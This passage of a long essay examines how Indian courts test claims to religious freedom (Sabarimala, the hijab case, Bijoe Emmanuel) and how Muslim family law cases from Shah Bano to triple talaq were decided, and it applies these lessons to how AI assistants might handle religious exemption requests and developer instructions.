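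New religions have done badly under the test. Ananda Marga, a Hindu order founded in 1955, introduced a dance called the tandava in 1966. Its members wanted to perform it in the streets of Calcutta with knives, live snakes and human skulls, and the police refused permission. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the dance could not be essential because the order had existed for eleven years without it. The order then revised its scripture to prescribe the dance in public. In 2004 two of three judges ruled against the order again, reasoning that the essential part of a religion is the core on which its founders built it and that later additions do not count. Under this reasoning, even the founder could not add a duty to his religion. The court could have upheld the police decision on grounds of public order because of the knives, without ruling on theology.

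Collur (2022), in *Secularism in India & the Sabarimala Judgment*, criticises the wide discretion that the doctrine gives judges. In these cases they relied on scripture, history, the existence of an alternative and the date of a practice, and they had no rule for choosing among these.

### Three silent pupils and a headscarf

The court took a different approach to three children in Kerala who belonged to the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian group whose members refuse to take part in national rituals. Bijoe, Binu Mol and Bindu Emmanuel stood respectfully for the national anthem at school each morning but did not sing it. In 1985 the school expelled them. Justice O. Chinnappa Reddy wrote in *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986) that the test is whether the believer holds a belief "genuinely and conscientiously", and that a judge's own view of it is irrelevant. He ordered the school to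 take the children back.

The children's sincerity was only one reason they won this case. They had good evidence of it, since Witnesses in other countries had gone to court over similar beliefs. But no statute required anyone to sing, so the state had only departmental circulars to rely on, and the court also held that the right to free speech protected the children's silence. A sincere believer is less certain to win against a clear statute with a good purpose.

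The hijab case of 2022 raised that difficulty. Karnataka ordered students to wear the uniform their colleges prescribed, and colleges turned away Muslim girls who wore headscarves. The state's High Court upheld the order, partly because it read the Quran as recommending the headscarf without requiring it. When the girls appealed, the two Supreme Court judges who heard the case disagreed. Justice Hemant Gupta thought that a secular state school could require the same dress of everyone, whether or not the headscarf was essential to Islam. Justice Sudhanshu Dhulia thought the High Court should never have examined whether it was essential. He thought it was enough that the girls sincerely wanted to wear the headscarf and harmed nobody by wearing it, and he worried that some of them would lose their education because of the order. The judges sent the case to the Chief Justice so that a larger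 panel could decide it.

The two judges disagreed about how much a school gains from uniformity and how much a girl loses by it. Judges can answer those questions from ordinary evidence, and neither judge had to decide what Islam requires.

### The ban at Sabarimala

Sabarimala is a hilltop temple in Kerala dedicated to the god Ayyappa. Many pilgrims prepare with 41 days of penance. By custom the temple did not admit women between the ages of 10 and 50. A priest told the Kerala High Court that young women could not worship there because Ayyappa takes the form of a permanent celibate at the temple. The High Court upheld the ban in 1991. It added that women who menstruate cannot complete the penance, and that the ban affected only an age group, "not women as a class".

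The Indian Young Lawyers Association challenged the ban in the Supreme Court in 2006. A 1965 Kerala Act opened public temples to every class of Hindus, but Rule 3(b), which the state government made under the Act, allowed temples to exclude women where custom did so. Chief Justice Dipak Misra (2018) wrote in *Indian Young Lawyers Association versus The State of Kerala* that the state government took contrary positions in its 2007 and 2016 affidavits. The petitioners said that the temple's managers had given another reason for the ban, the difficulty of the climb through dense forest.

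On 28 September 2018 the court struck down the ban by four votes to one. The judges in the majority reached that result by different routes:

- Misra, with whom Justice Khanwilkar agreed, held that Ayyappa's devotees were not a separate denomination and that the ban was not essential to Hinduism. Rule 3(b) also contradicted the Act that it was supposed to carry out.
- Justice R. F. Nariman was willing to assume that the ban was essential to the worshippers' faith. It still had to fall, because women had an equal right to practise their religion under Article 25 and the 1965 Act opened the temple to them.
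- Chandrachud proposed an anti-exclusion principle. Religions may settle their own doctrines, but religious freedom gives way when a practice excludes people in a manner that harms their dignity or blocks their access to basic goods. He also found that the ban was not essential, so he would have reached the same result under the old test.

Misra's finding on denominations affected his answer about whether the ban was essential. If Ayyappa's devotees are ordinary Hindus, a judge compares the ban with Hinduism as a whole, and most Hindu temples admit women. If they are a separate group, the judge compares it with the worship of a celibate god at one shrine, and the ban looks far more important. Rajeev Dhavan, a senior advocate, made a related complaint in 2026 that believers lose their rights under Article 25 once judges call a practice inessential, and that a group loses its rights under Article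 26 once judges deny that it is a denomination.

Justice Indu Malhotra, the only woman on the panel, dissented. She thought courts should not judge religious practices by their own idea of what is rational, except where a practice is oppressive or a social evil such as sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' pyres. She considered the devotees a denomination and thought the temple's own account of its practice should settle whether the practice was essential. She also objected that the petitioners were not devotees. Her exception still requires a judge to decide what counts as oppressive, and a woman barred from the temple for forty years of her life may well disagree with the judge.

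### From the 2018 ruling to nine judges

Large protests followed. Two women entered the temple after the ruling, and the priest performed a purification ritual when they left. Their lawyer, Indira Jaising, told the court in 2026 that no other women had succeeded in entering because the state had not cooperated, LiveLaw reported. According to the Supreme Court Observer, one of the two has never gone back, although the Supreme Court ordered the police to protect her.

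The court received more than 50 petitions to review its ruling, including one from the National Ayyappa Devotees (Women's) Association. In November 2019 three of five judges postponed the review and sent seven general questions to a larger panel. The questions concern the extent of religious freedom under Article 25, how it relates to a denomination's rights under Article 26, whether other fundamental rights limit Article 26, what "morality" means, how far courts may review a religious practice, who counts as a "section of Hindus" for temple entry, and whether outsiders may challenge a denomination's practice. The judges noted in their order that worshippers of the same god may regard a practice as essential at one temple and not at another, which is a problem for any single answer about which practices are essential (Supreme Court of India, 2019).

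Nine judges heard arguments in the Sabarimala reference for 16 days between 7 April and 14 May 2026, but they had not ruled by early December. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*, Justice Nagarathna gave 18 December as her estimate for the verdict while hearing a dispute over the Knanaya, a Catholic community that allegedly expels members who marry outside it. The 2018 Sabarimala ruling remains the law in the meantime.

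Solicitor General Tushar Mehta asked the judges to return to the position of 1954. According to the Supreme Court Observer, he said that courts could check whether a practice exists but would need a "level of spiritual supremacy" to say whether it is essential. Articles 25 and 26 don't contain the word "essential". He wanted judges to ask whether a practice is religious, and then whether it violates public order, health, morality or another fundamental right. The second question seems to let judges consider the right to equality again. But Mehta also argued that they should apply such rights from the believers' point of view and not by the ordinary standard of reasonableness, and few practices would ever fail that test.

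Other defenders of the ban want judges to do even less. Jayanth Muthuraj said that the inquiry should stop once a practice is found to be religious. The Supreme Court Observer reported that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked how a court could test even that, since Hinduism has no single text to consult. Judges can also easily move the line between religious and social practices. When a lawyer for the other side cited sati as a practice that must yield even if it were essential, Justice Nagarathna replied that sati was social, not religious. If judges stop asking whether a practice is essential, they may instead exclude practices they dislike by calling them social.

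Many opponents of the ban also wanted to drop the test. Shadan Farasat called it a "narrow bottleneck" that lets nothing into the bottle. He proposed that judges first ask whether a belief is sincere and then weigh it against other people's rights. Menaka Guruswamy preferred the proportionality test that courts already apply to many restrictions on rights. K. Parameshwar, appointed to assist the court, called the existing test elitist because many tribal faiths, and groups such as the Bishnoi, cannot meet rigid doctrinal tests. Justice Nagarathna suggested that judges might keep it only as an aid.

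The state of Kerala defended the test. Its lawyer, Jaideep Gupta, said that judges who apply it only assess evidence and do not replace anyone's theology. Jaising also wanted to keep the test, and to have courts also ask how badly the injured person suffers. She said a court might tolerate a minor injury for a time, but a substantial one would force it to choose which right prevails. She argued that a worshipper has a right to enter the temple but not to dictate how a priest performs a ceremony. Justice M. M. Sundresh feared that if everyone could reject the practices they disliked, little would remain of any religion.

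Justice Nagarathna pointed out that a woman could visit other Ayyappa temples until she turned 50. That reduces her loss, but it also weakens the argument for the ban, since Ayyappa's worshippers worship without one at almost all his other temples. They could answer that the god takes a celibate form only at Sabarimala.

### Four tests on the same facts

Judges using different tests would often reach different results on the same facts. The entries below show the result of each of the four tests in three disputes. Several are estimates because no court has applied all four tests.

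| Test | What the judge decides | Pupils who won't sing the anthem | Ban on women at Sabarimala | Street dance with knives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentiality | Whether the practice is essential to the religion | Uncertain, because it depends on proof of doctrine | Three judges said no, one said yes, and Nariman assumed that it was without deciding | Not protected, because it is too new |
| Sincerity | Whether the believer genuinely holds the belief | Protected | Both sides pass, so it settles nothing | Passes, but public order may still limit it |
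| Anti-exclusion | Whether the practice excludes people in a way that harms dignity or access to basic goods | Protected, since it excludes nobody | Not protected, on Chandrachud's view of the harm | No exclusion, but public order may still limit it |
| Proportionality | Whether a restriction has a good aim, works, is the mildest option and is worth the harm | Protected, since silence disrupts nothing | Depends on who has to justify what | Protected without the knives |

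A sincerity test works well when the believer bears most of the burden of the practice. The Emmanuel children kept quiet, and nobody else had to do anything. The test doesn't help at Sabarimala, where the priest who wants to keep women out and the woman who wants to worship may be equally sincere.

The anti-exclusion principle addresses that conflict, but a judge applying it has to interpret whether worship at a particular temple is a basic good and whether exclusion from it harms dignity. Several women's groups support the ban, and Justice Nagarathna remarked that many women do not regard it as a disability. Women subject to the same rule may accept it as devotion or feel that the temple treats them as impure. The principle also offers little help when nobody is excluded, as with the knife dance, so judges would need another test for such cases.

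The four questions of the proportionality test can favour either party, depending on which restriction the judge examines. If the temple must justify keeping women out, the judge would look for a milder rule, such as admitting them on certain days. The Kerala High Court considered this in 1991 and rejected it on the ground that women could not complete the penance. If the state must justify forcing the temple open, the judge would look for a milder measure the state could take, and could leave Sabarimala alone because women can worship at other Ayyappa temples.

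Proportionality is better at narrowing a rule than at choosing between two rights. According to LiveLaw, Guruswamy pointed out that Kerala's Rule 3 kept women from the temple, its tanks and springs, and the paths leading to it. A judge who respected the god's celibacy could still strike down the ban on using the paths. According to the Supreme Court Observer, M. R. Shamshad, who appeared for the All India Muslim Personal Law Board, objected that proportionality would not keep judges out of theology, because they must know what a religion teaches before they can say whether a restriction is excessive. He is partly right. A judge can avoid asking what the whole religion requires, but must still find out what the believer in the case would lose.

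### A procedure for an AI assistant

Users will also ask AI assistants for exemptions from the developer's rules they enforce. An assistant cannot grant one merely because the user makes a good case, since a developer's instructions normally outrank a user's. The developer has to say in advance which rules the assistant may vary and who should decide the other requests. The illustrative procedure below draws on all of the tests except essentiality, and the assistant would work through its four questions in order.

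1. What does the person want to do differently, and which rule prevents it? The assistant asks about the practical change and does not ask for proof of doctrine.
2. Would the change break a floor? If so, the assistant refuses, however sincere the person is.
3. Who else would bear the cost, and have they agreed to it?
4. Would a narrower change meet the same need?

The assistant grants requests that place little burden on other people. It sends the rest, along with its answers to the four questions, to a person at the developer, so the user doesn't have to start over.

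The order of the questions matters because an assistant that asked about narrower changes first might spend a long conversation looking for a polite version of something it should refuse. The list has no question about sincerity because the assistant would normally assume the user is sincere.

### A nurse who keeps the Sabbath

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to plan shifts. A ward has eight nurses and needs two every Saturday, or 104 Saturday shifts a year. The rule is that the nurses share these shifts equally, so each works 13. One nurse, a Seventh-day Adventist, asks never to work on Saturdays because her church keeps the Sabbath that day.

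Her request is clear, but it conflicts with the rule that nurses share Saturdays equally. The ward would still meet its minimum staffing as long as somebody else covers her shifts. The other seven nurses would each work almost 15 Saturdays instead of 13, and nobody has asked them about it.

The assistant can then look for a narrower change. The Sabbath lasts from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday, so the nurse may be able to work on Saturday night. She could also take 13 Sunday shifts from her colleagues in exchange for her Saturday shifts, so that each of them works nearly two more Saturdays and nearly two fewer Sundays a year. If the hospital has authorised the assistant to arrange swaps that leave nobody with more weekend work, the assistant can offer this one to the other nurses and confirm it when enough of them accept.

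The answer may change as requests add up. If three of the eight nurses had Saturdays off, the remaining five would work almost 21 Saturdays each, eight more than under the rule. The assistant should send all three requests to the ward manager, who could hire a weekend nurse or divide the free Saturdays among the three nurses. It should not grant the first two requests in full and refuse the third because it came last.

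### A temple that wants to turn women away

Suppose the board of a temple like Sabarimala builds a booking assistant. The AI company requires developers to treat the sexes equally but lets religious bodies ask for exemptions. The board wants the assistant to refuse bookings from women aged 10 to 50.

The board may be as sincere as the nurse. But if the temple is in Kerala and the 2018 ruling covers it, refusing these bookings would be illegal, and not helping with illegal conduct is a minimum requirement in OpenAI's Model Spec. The assistant should therefore decline the instruction for now. If the nine judges restore the ban, refusing the bookings would no longer be illegal, and the AI company would have to consider the harm of following the instruction.

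Women of those ages who want to worship would bear nearly all of the ban's burden. The nurse's colleagues could get a Sunday off in return for working a Saturday, but the board can't offer anything similar to a woman of 30, who would have to wait twenty years to worship. Other women's support for the ban doesn't mean that she consents to it.

A narrower exemption would reduce the harm. The assistant could decline to book entry to the shrine but still sell her bus tickets and lodging, following Guruswamy's point about the roads. It could ask her age but never ask about menstruation, since one of the lawyers assisting the court in 2018 argued that forcing women to disclose this violates their privacy. It should also tell her why it refused and which official can hear an objection.

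The company might prefer to have the temple's staff, rather than its model, answer such requests. This would not by itself get the woman into the temple, but a person there would have to make the decision and could make an exception. That seems the better choice for a rule that burdens one group so heavily and on which believers disagree.

### Why a model should not say what a faith requires

An assistant that applied an essentiality test could fail the Adventist nurse. Her church runs hospitals and permits caring for the sick on the Sabbath. An assistant that looked this up might tell her that her religion does not require the exemption, much as the judges told Muslim butchers in 1958 that they could sacrifice goats. She may know the teaching and hold herself to a stricter rule. The assistant's task depends on when she can work, and she is the best source on that.

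A model also has worse evidence than a court. Judges hear from both sides and can question witnesses, and they still disagreed about Ayyappa. A model usually gets one person's account and fills the gaps from its training data, which probably covers the tribal faiths Parameshwar mentioned as thinly as it covers Gond custom. The bias he saw in the essential practices test could be stronger in a model. A model's opinion also reaches many people at once. If it told every Muslim student who asked that the headscarf was optional, schools might start quoting it as a religious authority, even though no believer chose it as one.

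A model can still describe religious teaching. If a student asks whether Islam requires the headscarf, it should explain the relevant verses, what most scholars have concluded and who disagrees. A user who belongs to a particular school can ask for that school's answer. But the model should not use these answers to decide whether a believer's request counts as religious.

Shamshad's objection applies here too, because the assistant cannot arrange the nurse's shifts without learning when the Sabbath ends. But it can ask her, and a mistake about sunset is much easier to correct than a ruling that her belief is not really Adventist.

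### False claims

One objection to a sincerity test is that people will lie. A nurse who wants Saturdays off, for example, could falsely claim to be an Adventist. The Emmanuel children had to convince a court, but a user only has to type a sentence, and a model cannot watch the user's face or call witnesses.

Testing whether a practice is essential to a religion would not stop someone from lying to get an exemption, because the test doesn't check whether she is sincere. She only has to name a widely recognised practice, such as Saturday rest, which is easy to look up. The people most likely to fail are honest believers with unusual views, such as a nurse whose rule is stricter than her church's.

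A better defence is to make lying pointless. The nurse who gives up Saturdays takes 13 extra Sundays, so somebody who only wanted more free weekends would gain nothing by lying. Similarly, conscientious objectors in many countries did civilian work in place of military service, often for longer. Where a change burdens nobody, the developer can offer it to everyone without asking for reasons. A recipe assistant can leave out pork without asking whether the user avoids it because of religion, health or taste.

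People could still gain from some false claims. A student might invent a holy day to postpone an exam and get two more days to revise, which is unfair to the rest of the class. The assistant could offer an earlier date with a different paper, or ask students to register holy days at the start of term, before they know the exam dates. If neither is possible, it should pass the request to a teacher who knows the student. The teacher can ask whether the student has observed this holy day before, without asking whether her religion requires it.

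## Protecting individuals against their own community's rules

A community that wins an exemption or keeps its own family law gains some protection against state interference. Its leaders may also gain power over its members, as the head of the Bohras did when the Supreme Court upheld excommunication. In India, the debate over this problem has largely been about Muslim divorce law, in a series of cases that began with an order to pay 179 rupees a month in maintenance.

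### Why family law can harm women

When a state lets a minority run some of its own affairs in order to treat it fairly, some of the minority's members lose protections that other citizens have. Ayelet Shachar (2000), in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, calls this the paradox of multicultural vulnerability.

Shachar, a legal scholar, is concerned with rules that consistently burden the same members of a community, not with every rule that leaves somebody worse off. Her earlier article, *Group Identity and Women's Rights in Family Law* (1998), compares two powers that a state might give a Native American tribe. If the tribe controls its own economic development and opens a casino, compulsive gamblers may suffer, but only by accident. If it controls family law, its traditions may place the burden on the same people every time, usually women.

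She gives two reasons why women bear this burden. Communities use marriage and birth to decide who belongs, so they supervise women's marriages closely, as the Parsi trustees in Valsad did. Family law also determines who gets the property, the children and any support after a divorce, and a woman may leave a long marriage with almost nothing.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin was more sceptical of group rights. Her *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* described a "real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving endangered cultures. Shachar quotes her suggestion that some women might be better off if the culture they were born into gradually became extinct, but leaves out Okin's alternative, that the culture might change to support women's equality. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denied wanting to eliminate any culture and said she opposed special rights meant to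 preserve one. She also wanted officials to talk separately with young women before granting such rights, because older women often gain status by enforcing the rules they grew up with.

Shachar agrees with Okin about the danger to women but thinks Okin's solution makes them choose between their rights and their culture. Many women value their community even though its rules disadvantage them, and some work to change those rules from within. Others stay because they have no money or education of their own, and Shachar thinks Okin overlooks this.

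### The case against outside rescue

In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev (2001) replies that both writers trust the state too much. A state that has mistreated a minority, or let others mistreat it, has little standing to reform that minority's family law. He also expects such reforms to fail, because people under attack often hold more tightly to the practices that distinguish them. He contrasts India with Egypt, where a mostly Muslim legislature gave women an equal right to leave a marriage and met little protest. India's Parliament is mostly Hindu, so many Muslims would see the same reform there as an intrusion.

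He accepts that the state may still intervene when a group violates what he calls basic rights, which are physical security and subsistence. That exception may be larger than he intends, because many divorce disputes are about whether a woman will have enough to live on. His argument is also stronger against a legislature that rewrites a minority's law on its own initiative than against a court that hears a claim from a member of that minority.

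### Shah Bano and the Act that followed

Shah Bano had been married for 43 years and had raised five children when her husband, a successful lawyer, put her out of the house. He paid her 200 rupees a month for about two years and then stopped. She applied for maintenance under section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. This section applies to people of every religion and lets a magistrate order a man with sufficient means to support a wife or former wife who cannot support herself. He responded by divorcing her, then paid 3,000 rupees as mahr, the dower he had promised when they married, and a further sum for iddat, the waiting period after a divorce, usually about three months. He argued that Muslim law required nothing more.

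A magistrate ordered Shah Bano's former husband, who earned about 5,000 rupees a month, to pay her 25 a month in maintenance, and the High Court raised this to 179. In 1985 five judges of the Supreme Court, none of them Muslim, upheld the High Court's order. They held that section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure would override personal law if the two conflicted. That holding was enough to decide the case, but the judges also interpreted two verses of the Quran as requiring a man to provide for his divorced wife, and they urged the government to enact a uniform civil code.

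Large protests followed. Some Muslim social workers and women's organisations supported Shah Bano, but Spinner-Halev writes that the judges' reading of the Quran added to the anger. Hindu militants were then demanding the site of a mosque in Ayodhya, and many Muslims saw the ruling as part of the same pressure to assimilate. In November 1985, after religious leaders in her city visited her, Shah Bano disowned her victory in an open letter. It is hard to tell how freely she did so. Either way, winning in court had made her the subject of a national dispute between Hindus and Muslims.

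Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986. Section 3 requires a former husband to make "a reasonable and fair provision and maintenance" for his divorced wife "within the iddat period". If she cannot support herself after that, section 4 makes her maintenance the responsibility of the relatives who would inherit from her, and then of the state Wakf Board, which oversees Muslim charitable endowments. Under section 5, a divorced couple can choose the general law, section 125, instead, but only if both declare that they want it, so the husband could block his former wife's return to it.

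### How judges reread the Act

Several High Courts, beginning with Gujarat in 1988, read section 3 in women's favour, while others limited the husband's duty to the iddat period. Danial Latifi, who had been Shah Bano's lawyer, challenged the Act itself, and five Supreme Court judges settled the question in *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India* (2001).

The judges read "within the iddat period" as the husband's deadline to act, not as a limit on how long the money had to last. They noted that the Act requires him to "make" a provision and "pay" maintenance, which suggested two separate duties, and that a provision is something arranged in advance for future needs. Section 4 mentions only maintenance, so the duty to make a provision had to be the husband's alone. He must therefore arrange, within about three months of the divorce, fair support that lasts until his former wife dies or remarries.

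The Muslim Personal Law Board, a private body that defends Muslim family law, had told the judges that the Act's main purpose was to undo Shah Bano's case. The judges wrote that its purpose "appears to be" to let husbands avoid paying after iddat, and admitted that their conclusion might look "ironical". They reached it partly because the other reading would probably have violated the rights to equality and life, and courts prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute valid.

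The ruling's reading of the 1986 Act is an unconvincing account of what Parliament wanted, but it had practical advantages. Muslims kept a separate statute, the judges declined to reinterpret the Quran, and divorced women regained most of what they had lost. They could also receive larger monthly payments than before, since section 125 had long capped maintenance at 500 rupees a month and the 1986 Act had no cap. But the ruling left procedural questions open. The Supreme Court of India (2020) was still considering whether family courts could hear claims under the Act, and the two judges disagreed.

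A man in Telangana divorced his wife in 2017 and, by his account, offered her 15,000 rupees for iddat, which she refused. She applied under section 125, and the High Court set interim maintenance at 10,000 rupees a month. His lawyer argued before the Supreme Court of India in *Mohd. Abdul Samad versus The State of Telangana & Anr* (2024) that divorced Muslim women could not use section 125 because the 1986 Act was better for them.

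Two judges rejected this in separate opinions, and Bar and Bench reported their main conclusion that section 125 applies to all women. Justice Nagarathna reasoned that section 3 of the 1986 Act opens by setting aside other laws in order to give women an additional right, according to Verdictum's *Maintenance Is Not Charity; Muslim Women Also Have Right To Seek It*. A divorced Muslim woman can now choose between two remedies:

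| | Section 125 | Section 3 of the 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Wives and divorced women of any religion | Women who married and divorced under Muslim law |
| What she must show | She cannot support herself, and he has the means but neglects or refuses to | He has the means but did not make fair provision during iddat |
| What she can get | A monthly allowance until she remarries | Provision for her future, maintenance, unpaid mahr and her own property |
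| Time limit for the court | 60 days for interim support, as far as possible | One month, unless that is impracticable |
| Prison term if he does not pay | Up to one month | Up to one year |

(Section 144 of a new criminal procedure code replaced section 125 in July 2024 and has much the same effect.)

Courts can take much longer than the time limits allow. The woman in Telangana filed her case in 2019, and the family court did not order interim support until June 2023. It took nearly forty years to establish that a divorced Muslim woman could use the same section as Shah Bano, and a woman who uses it may still wait years for money she needs for food and rent.

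### Instant triple talaq

Shayara Bano, a woman from Uttarakhand, brought the leading petition against triple talaq after her husband divorced her in writing in 2015, thirteen years into their marriage. Muslim women's groups supported her, and the Muslim Personal Law Board opposed her. The Supreme Court set the practice aside in 2017, but a husband in Telangana pronounced a triple talaq about a month later, on 25 September.

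She won by three votes to two, but the majority did not agree on the reason. Justice Nariman, with Justice Lalit, held that the Shariat Act of 1937 had made instant talaq statute law, so it had to respect the right to equality. It failed to do so because a man could end a marriage on a whim, with no attempt at reconciliation. Justice Kurian Joseph did not agree that the Act regulated divorce. He held that instant talaq had never been valid Muslim law because it contradicts the Quran, which calls for reconciliation first. He relied on a 2002 decision in which the court had required a reasonable cause and an attempt to reconcile.

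Chief Justice Khehar and Justice Nazeer dissented. They thought triple talaq was part of the faith of most Indian Sunnis and that only Parliament could end it. They would have barred husbands from using it for six months while Parliament considered a law.

Joseph agreed with the dissenters that the 1937 Act did not expose Muslim divorce rules to review for equality, so Nariman's argument had only two votes. The case therefore helped wives facing instant talaq but did little for a Muslim daughter who objects to her share of an inheritance. Joseph's reasoning was probably the easiest for believers to accept, because he held that the practice broke their own law. But it required Joseph, a Christian, to interpret the Quran, and many Muslims had resented non-Muslim judges doing so in Shah Bano's case.

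In 2019 Parliament declared instant talaq void and made pronouncing it a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The government argued that men were ignoring the court's ruling, and the husband in Telangana is one example. Opponents replied that a void talaq leaves the marriage intact, so the law imprisons a man for words that have no legal effect. They added that a man in prison cannot support his wife, and that Hindu men who abandon their wives face no similar criminal penalty.

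The Act gives the wife some control over the case. Only she or a relative by blood or marriage can start it, she can ask a magistrate to let her settle it, and the magistrate must hear her before granting bail. But her brother could still have her husband arrested against her wishes. Section 5 is more useful to most women because it entitles a wife to an allowance for herself and her children. Parliament could have provided this allowance without the prison sentence. According to Legal Wires' *Muslim Women Can Seek Maintenance from Husband After Divorce*, the 2024 ruling lets her seek the allowance or use section 125 instead.

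### Leaving a community's law

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, thinks the state should not interfere with minority groups as long as their members are free to leave. India's Special Marriage Act of 1954 offers a partial exit. Couples who marry under it can keep their religions, but the Act governs their marriage and divorce, and the 1986 Act on Muslim divorce does not apply to them.

The couple must first give notice to a marriage officer in a district where one of them has lived for at least thirty days. The officer displays the notice, sends a copy for display in any other district where either of them has a permanent home, and waits thirty days for objections. Objections are valid only on legal grounds, such as one party being already married or too young. But disapproving relatives can also use the notice to find the couple, and they may threaten them or lock a daughter in the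 house. Hindu and Muslim weddings need no such notice. Kerala stopped putting these notices online in 2020 after people circulated them to harass interfaith couples, and in 2021 the Allahabad High Court let couples in Uttar Pradesh ask the officer not to publish theirs.

Marrying under the Special Marriage Act changes the law that governs who inherits the couple's property and their children's, unless both spouses are Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh or Jain. It does not change the law that governs what a woman inherits from her parents, so a Muslim daughter who marries under the Act normally still inherits from her father under Muslim law. A Hindu who marries a non-Hindu under the Act also stops being a member of any undivided family that owns property jointly.

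Shachar's main objection to Kukathas is that the people who most need to leave a community are often the least able to. They may lack money, confidence, contacts or the majority's language, and most were born into the community and never agreed to its rules. Once her husband had married a second wife, Shah Bano could not even register their marriage under the 1954 Act, which requires that neither partner have another living spouse. The choice that section 5 of the 1986 Act later offered divorced women also required the husband's agreement.

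The option to leave can still push a community to reform. Under Hanafi law in colonial India, a wife had almost no way to divorce an unwilling husband, but courts treated her marriage as over if she left Islam, and some women left for that reason. Alarmed scholars, led by Ashraf Ali Thanawi, endorsed wider grounds for divorce from another school of Islamic law. In 1939 the legislature let Muslim wives seek divorce for cruelty, desertion and lack of support. The same Act provided that leaving Islam would no longer by itself end a marriage, which removed the exit that had helped wives win these rights.

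### How women choose between courts and clerics

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions*, Shachar proposes joint governance, in which a community would decide who belongs and whether a marriage has begun or ended, while the state would decide questions of property and support. Spinner-Halev, using the example of Jewish law in Israel, objects that this leaves men's power over divorce in place, so a husband may refuse to grant a divorce if it would cost him more. In India a Muslim husband can divorce without his wife's agreement, so the objection applies mainly when the wife wants to leave.

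For *Adjudication in Religious Family Laws* (2011), the political scientist Gopika Solanki studied marriage disputes among Hindus and Muslims in Mumbai. She found that people took these disputes to the family court, caste councils, Muslim clerics and women's organisations, and that women could turn to another if the first did not help. These bodies disagreed about what a wife was owed, which Solanki argues gave women room to bargain and to change community practice.

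The anthropologist Katherine Lemons studied sharia courts and other forums in Delhi for *Divorcing Traditions* (2019). Most of the people who brought cases to the sharia courts were women seeking a divorce, since a man could divorce without going to one. A cleric's divorce is usually quicker and cheaper than a state court's, and relatives and a future husband are more likely to accept it. But a wife who asks for a divorce by agreement often gives up her mahr, the money or property her husband pledged to her at marriage.

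In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to ban these sharia courts but held that nobody has to obey their rulings. This makes the choice between forums more valuable, since a woman can get a religious divorce from a cleric and then ask a magistrate for support. But Solanki's findings come from a large city with a family court and active women's groups. A woman in a village may have only one forum within reach, and even if there is a second, she has to know about it before she can use it to bargain.

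### A mosque federation's assistant

Suppose a federation of mosques builds an assistant that answers questions about marriage and divorce. The federation believes a husband's duty of support ends with iddat. A woman whose husband has just divorced her and offered her 15,000 rupees asks what else he owes.

The federation should be free to choose the language, the school of law, the scholars the assistant cites and the mediators it recommends. It may also have the assistant explain why the federation thinks a believer should accept the 15,000 rupees. The woman asking came to a mosque's service and may want exactly this answer. Lecturing her on women's rights instead would treat her as if she could not have chosen her religion for herself.

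But the answer could cost her a great deal. At the rate in the Telangana case, 10,000 rupees a month, a court order would pay her 120,000 rupees in the first year alone. As an illustration, an AI company could set a floor under which the assistant must tell her the following, whatever the federation's instructions:

- The answer is the federation's religious view, and Indian courts take a different one.
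- A magistrate can order her former husband to support her after iddat.
- She can apply without anyone's permission, and the state offers women free legal aid whatever their income.
- The federation can, or cannot, read this conversation.

Existing rules cover part of this. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, the model should tell users what it cannot help with, even if a developer objects, so that they can look elsewhere. That would help if the federation had banned all discussion of courts, but less if the assistant gave the iddat rule as the complete answer, though Anthropic's separate rules on honesty might help in that case. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what instructions a developer has given a model, and notes that they can always use OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. This is a right of exit, and it has the weakness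 that Shachar found in Kukathas's version, because the woman has no reason to leave until she suspects that the answer is incomplete.

The company should apply the same minimum protections to a Parsi trust, a Hindu caste association and a secular advice service for divorced fathers. Applying them only to Muslim organizations would provoke the resentment that Spinner-Halev describes, and with good reason.

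A Muslim woman whose AI system uses a religious federation's settings needs a way to turn them off. India's procedures for opting out of religious law suggest that the switch should take effect immediately, without a waiting period, notice to the federation or her husband's approval. She should be able to use it for a single question and keep the religious settings for everything else, since she may want a magistrate's order and still want to ask her mosque about prayer. A one-time switch is also safer on a shared phone because her husband might notice a permanent change, although he could still read the conversation unless she can delete it.

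The federation may object to paying for answers it considers wrong. The assistant could meet this objection by passing the user's question, with her consent, to a legal aid service or a general assistant. The federation would not have to host the second answer, but it could not hide that one exists.

### Guessing from a name

Suppose a woman called Shabana asks a general assistant with no religious settings about support after divorce. The assistant might guess from her name that she is Muslim, and then that she wants a religious answer. Even if each guess is usually right, both are right less often. If 90 per cent of women with such names were Muslim and 60 per cent of those wanted a religious answer, the assistant would be wrong for 46 per cent of the women.

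Shabana would also be worse off than the woman using the federation's assistant, who at least knew whose service it was. Shabana would see no setting to turn off, and might mistake the iddat rule for the law of India.

Hints such as a user's history can override the lowest-level rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which is reasonable for tone. But it would be dangerous if a name associated with a religion could change which legal rights the model mentions. A stored guess about a user's religion could also do harm if it reached a landlord or employer who discriminates against Muslims.

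The assistant does need one fact related to religion, the law under which Shabana married. It can ask her directly and explain that the answer affects which statutes she can use. If she prefers not to say, it can start with the general maintenance law, which covers her either way.

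## Finding out what a community values and who may say so

An assistant that offers a Hanafi or a Parsi perspective depends on somebody's description of what Hanafi Muslims or Parsis believe. British courts in India needed such descriptions from 1772, and the descriptions the courts adopted changed the communities themselves. Today several organisations compete to speak for Indian Muslims, and two large surveys let readers compare their positions with what ordinary Muslims told interviewers.

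### From custom to "Hindu" and "Muslim" law

*Islamic Law and the Colonial Encounter in British India* explains that Warren Hastings's courts applied religious law to family disputes but followed British procedure. Hastings wanted a book that the judges could consult. According to The Wire's *A Code of Gentoo Laws*, 11 Brahmans began writing one in Calcutta in May 1773 and finished a Sanskrit digest by early 1775. The British could not yet read Sanskrit, so the text was translated into spoken Bengali, then Persian, and finally English in 1776. Each translation could introduce mistakes, but the choice of authors probably mattered more, because Hastings dealt only with Hindus from privileged castes, who had little reason to question rules that favoured them.

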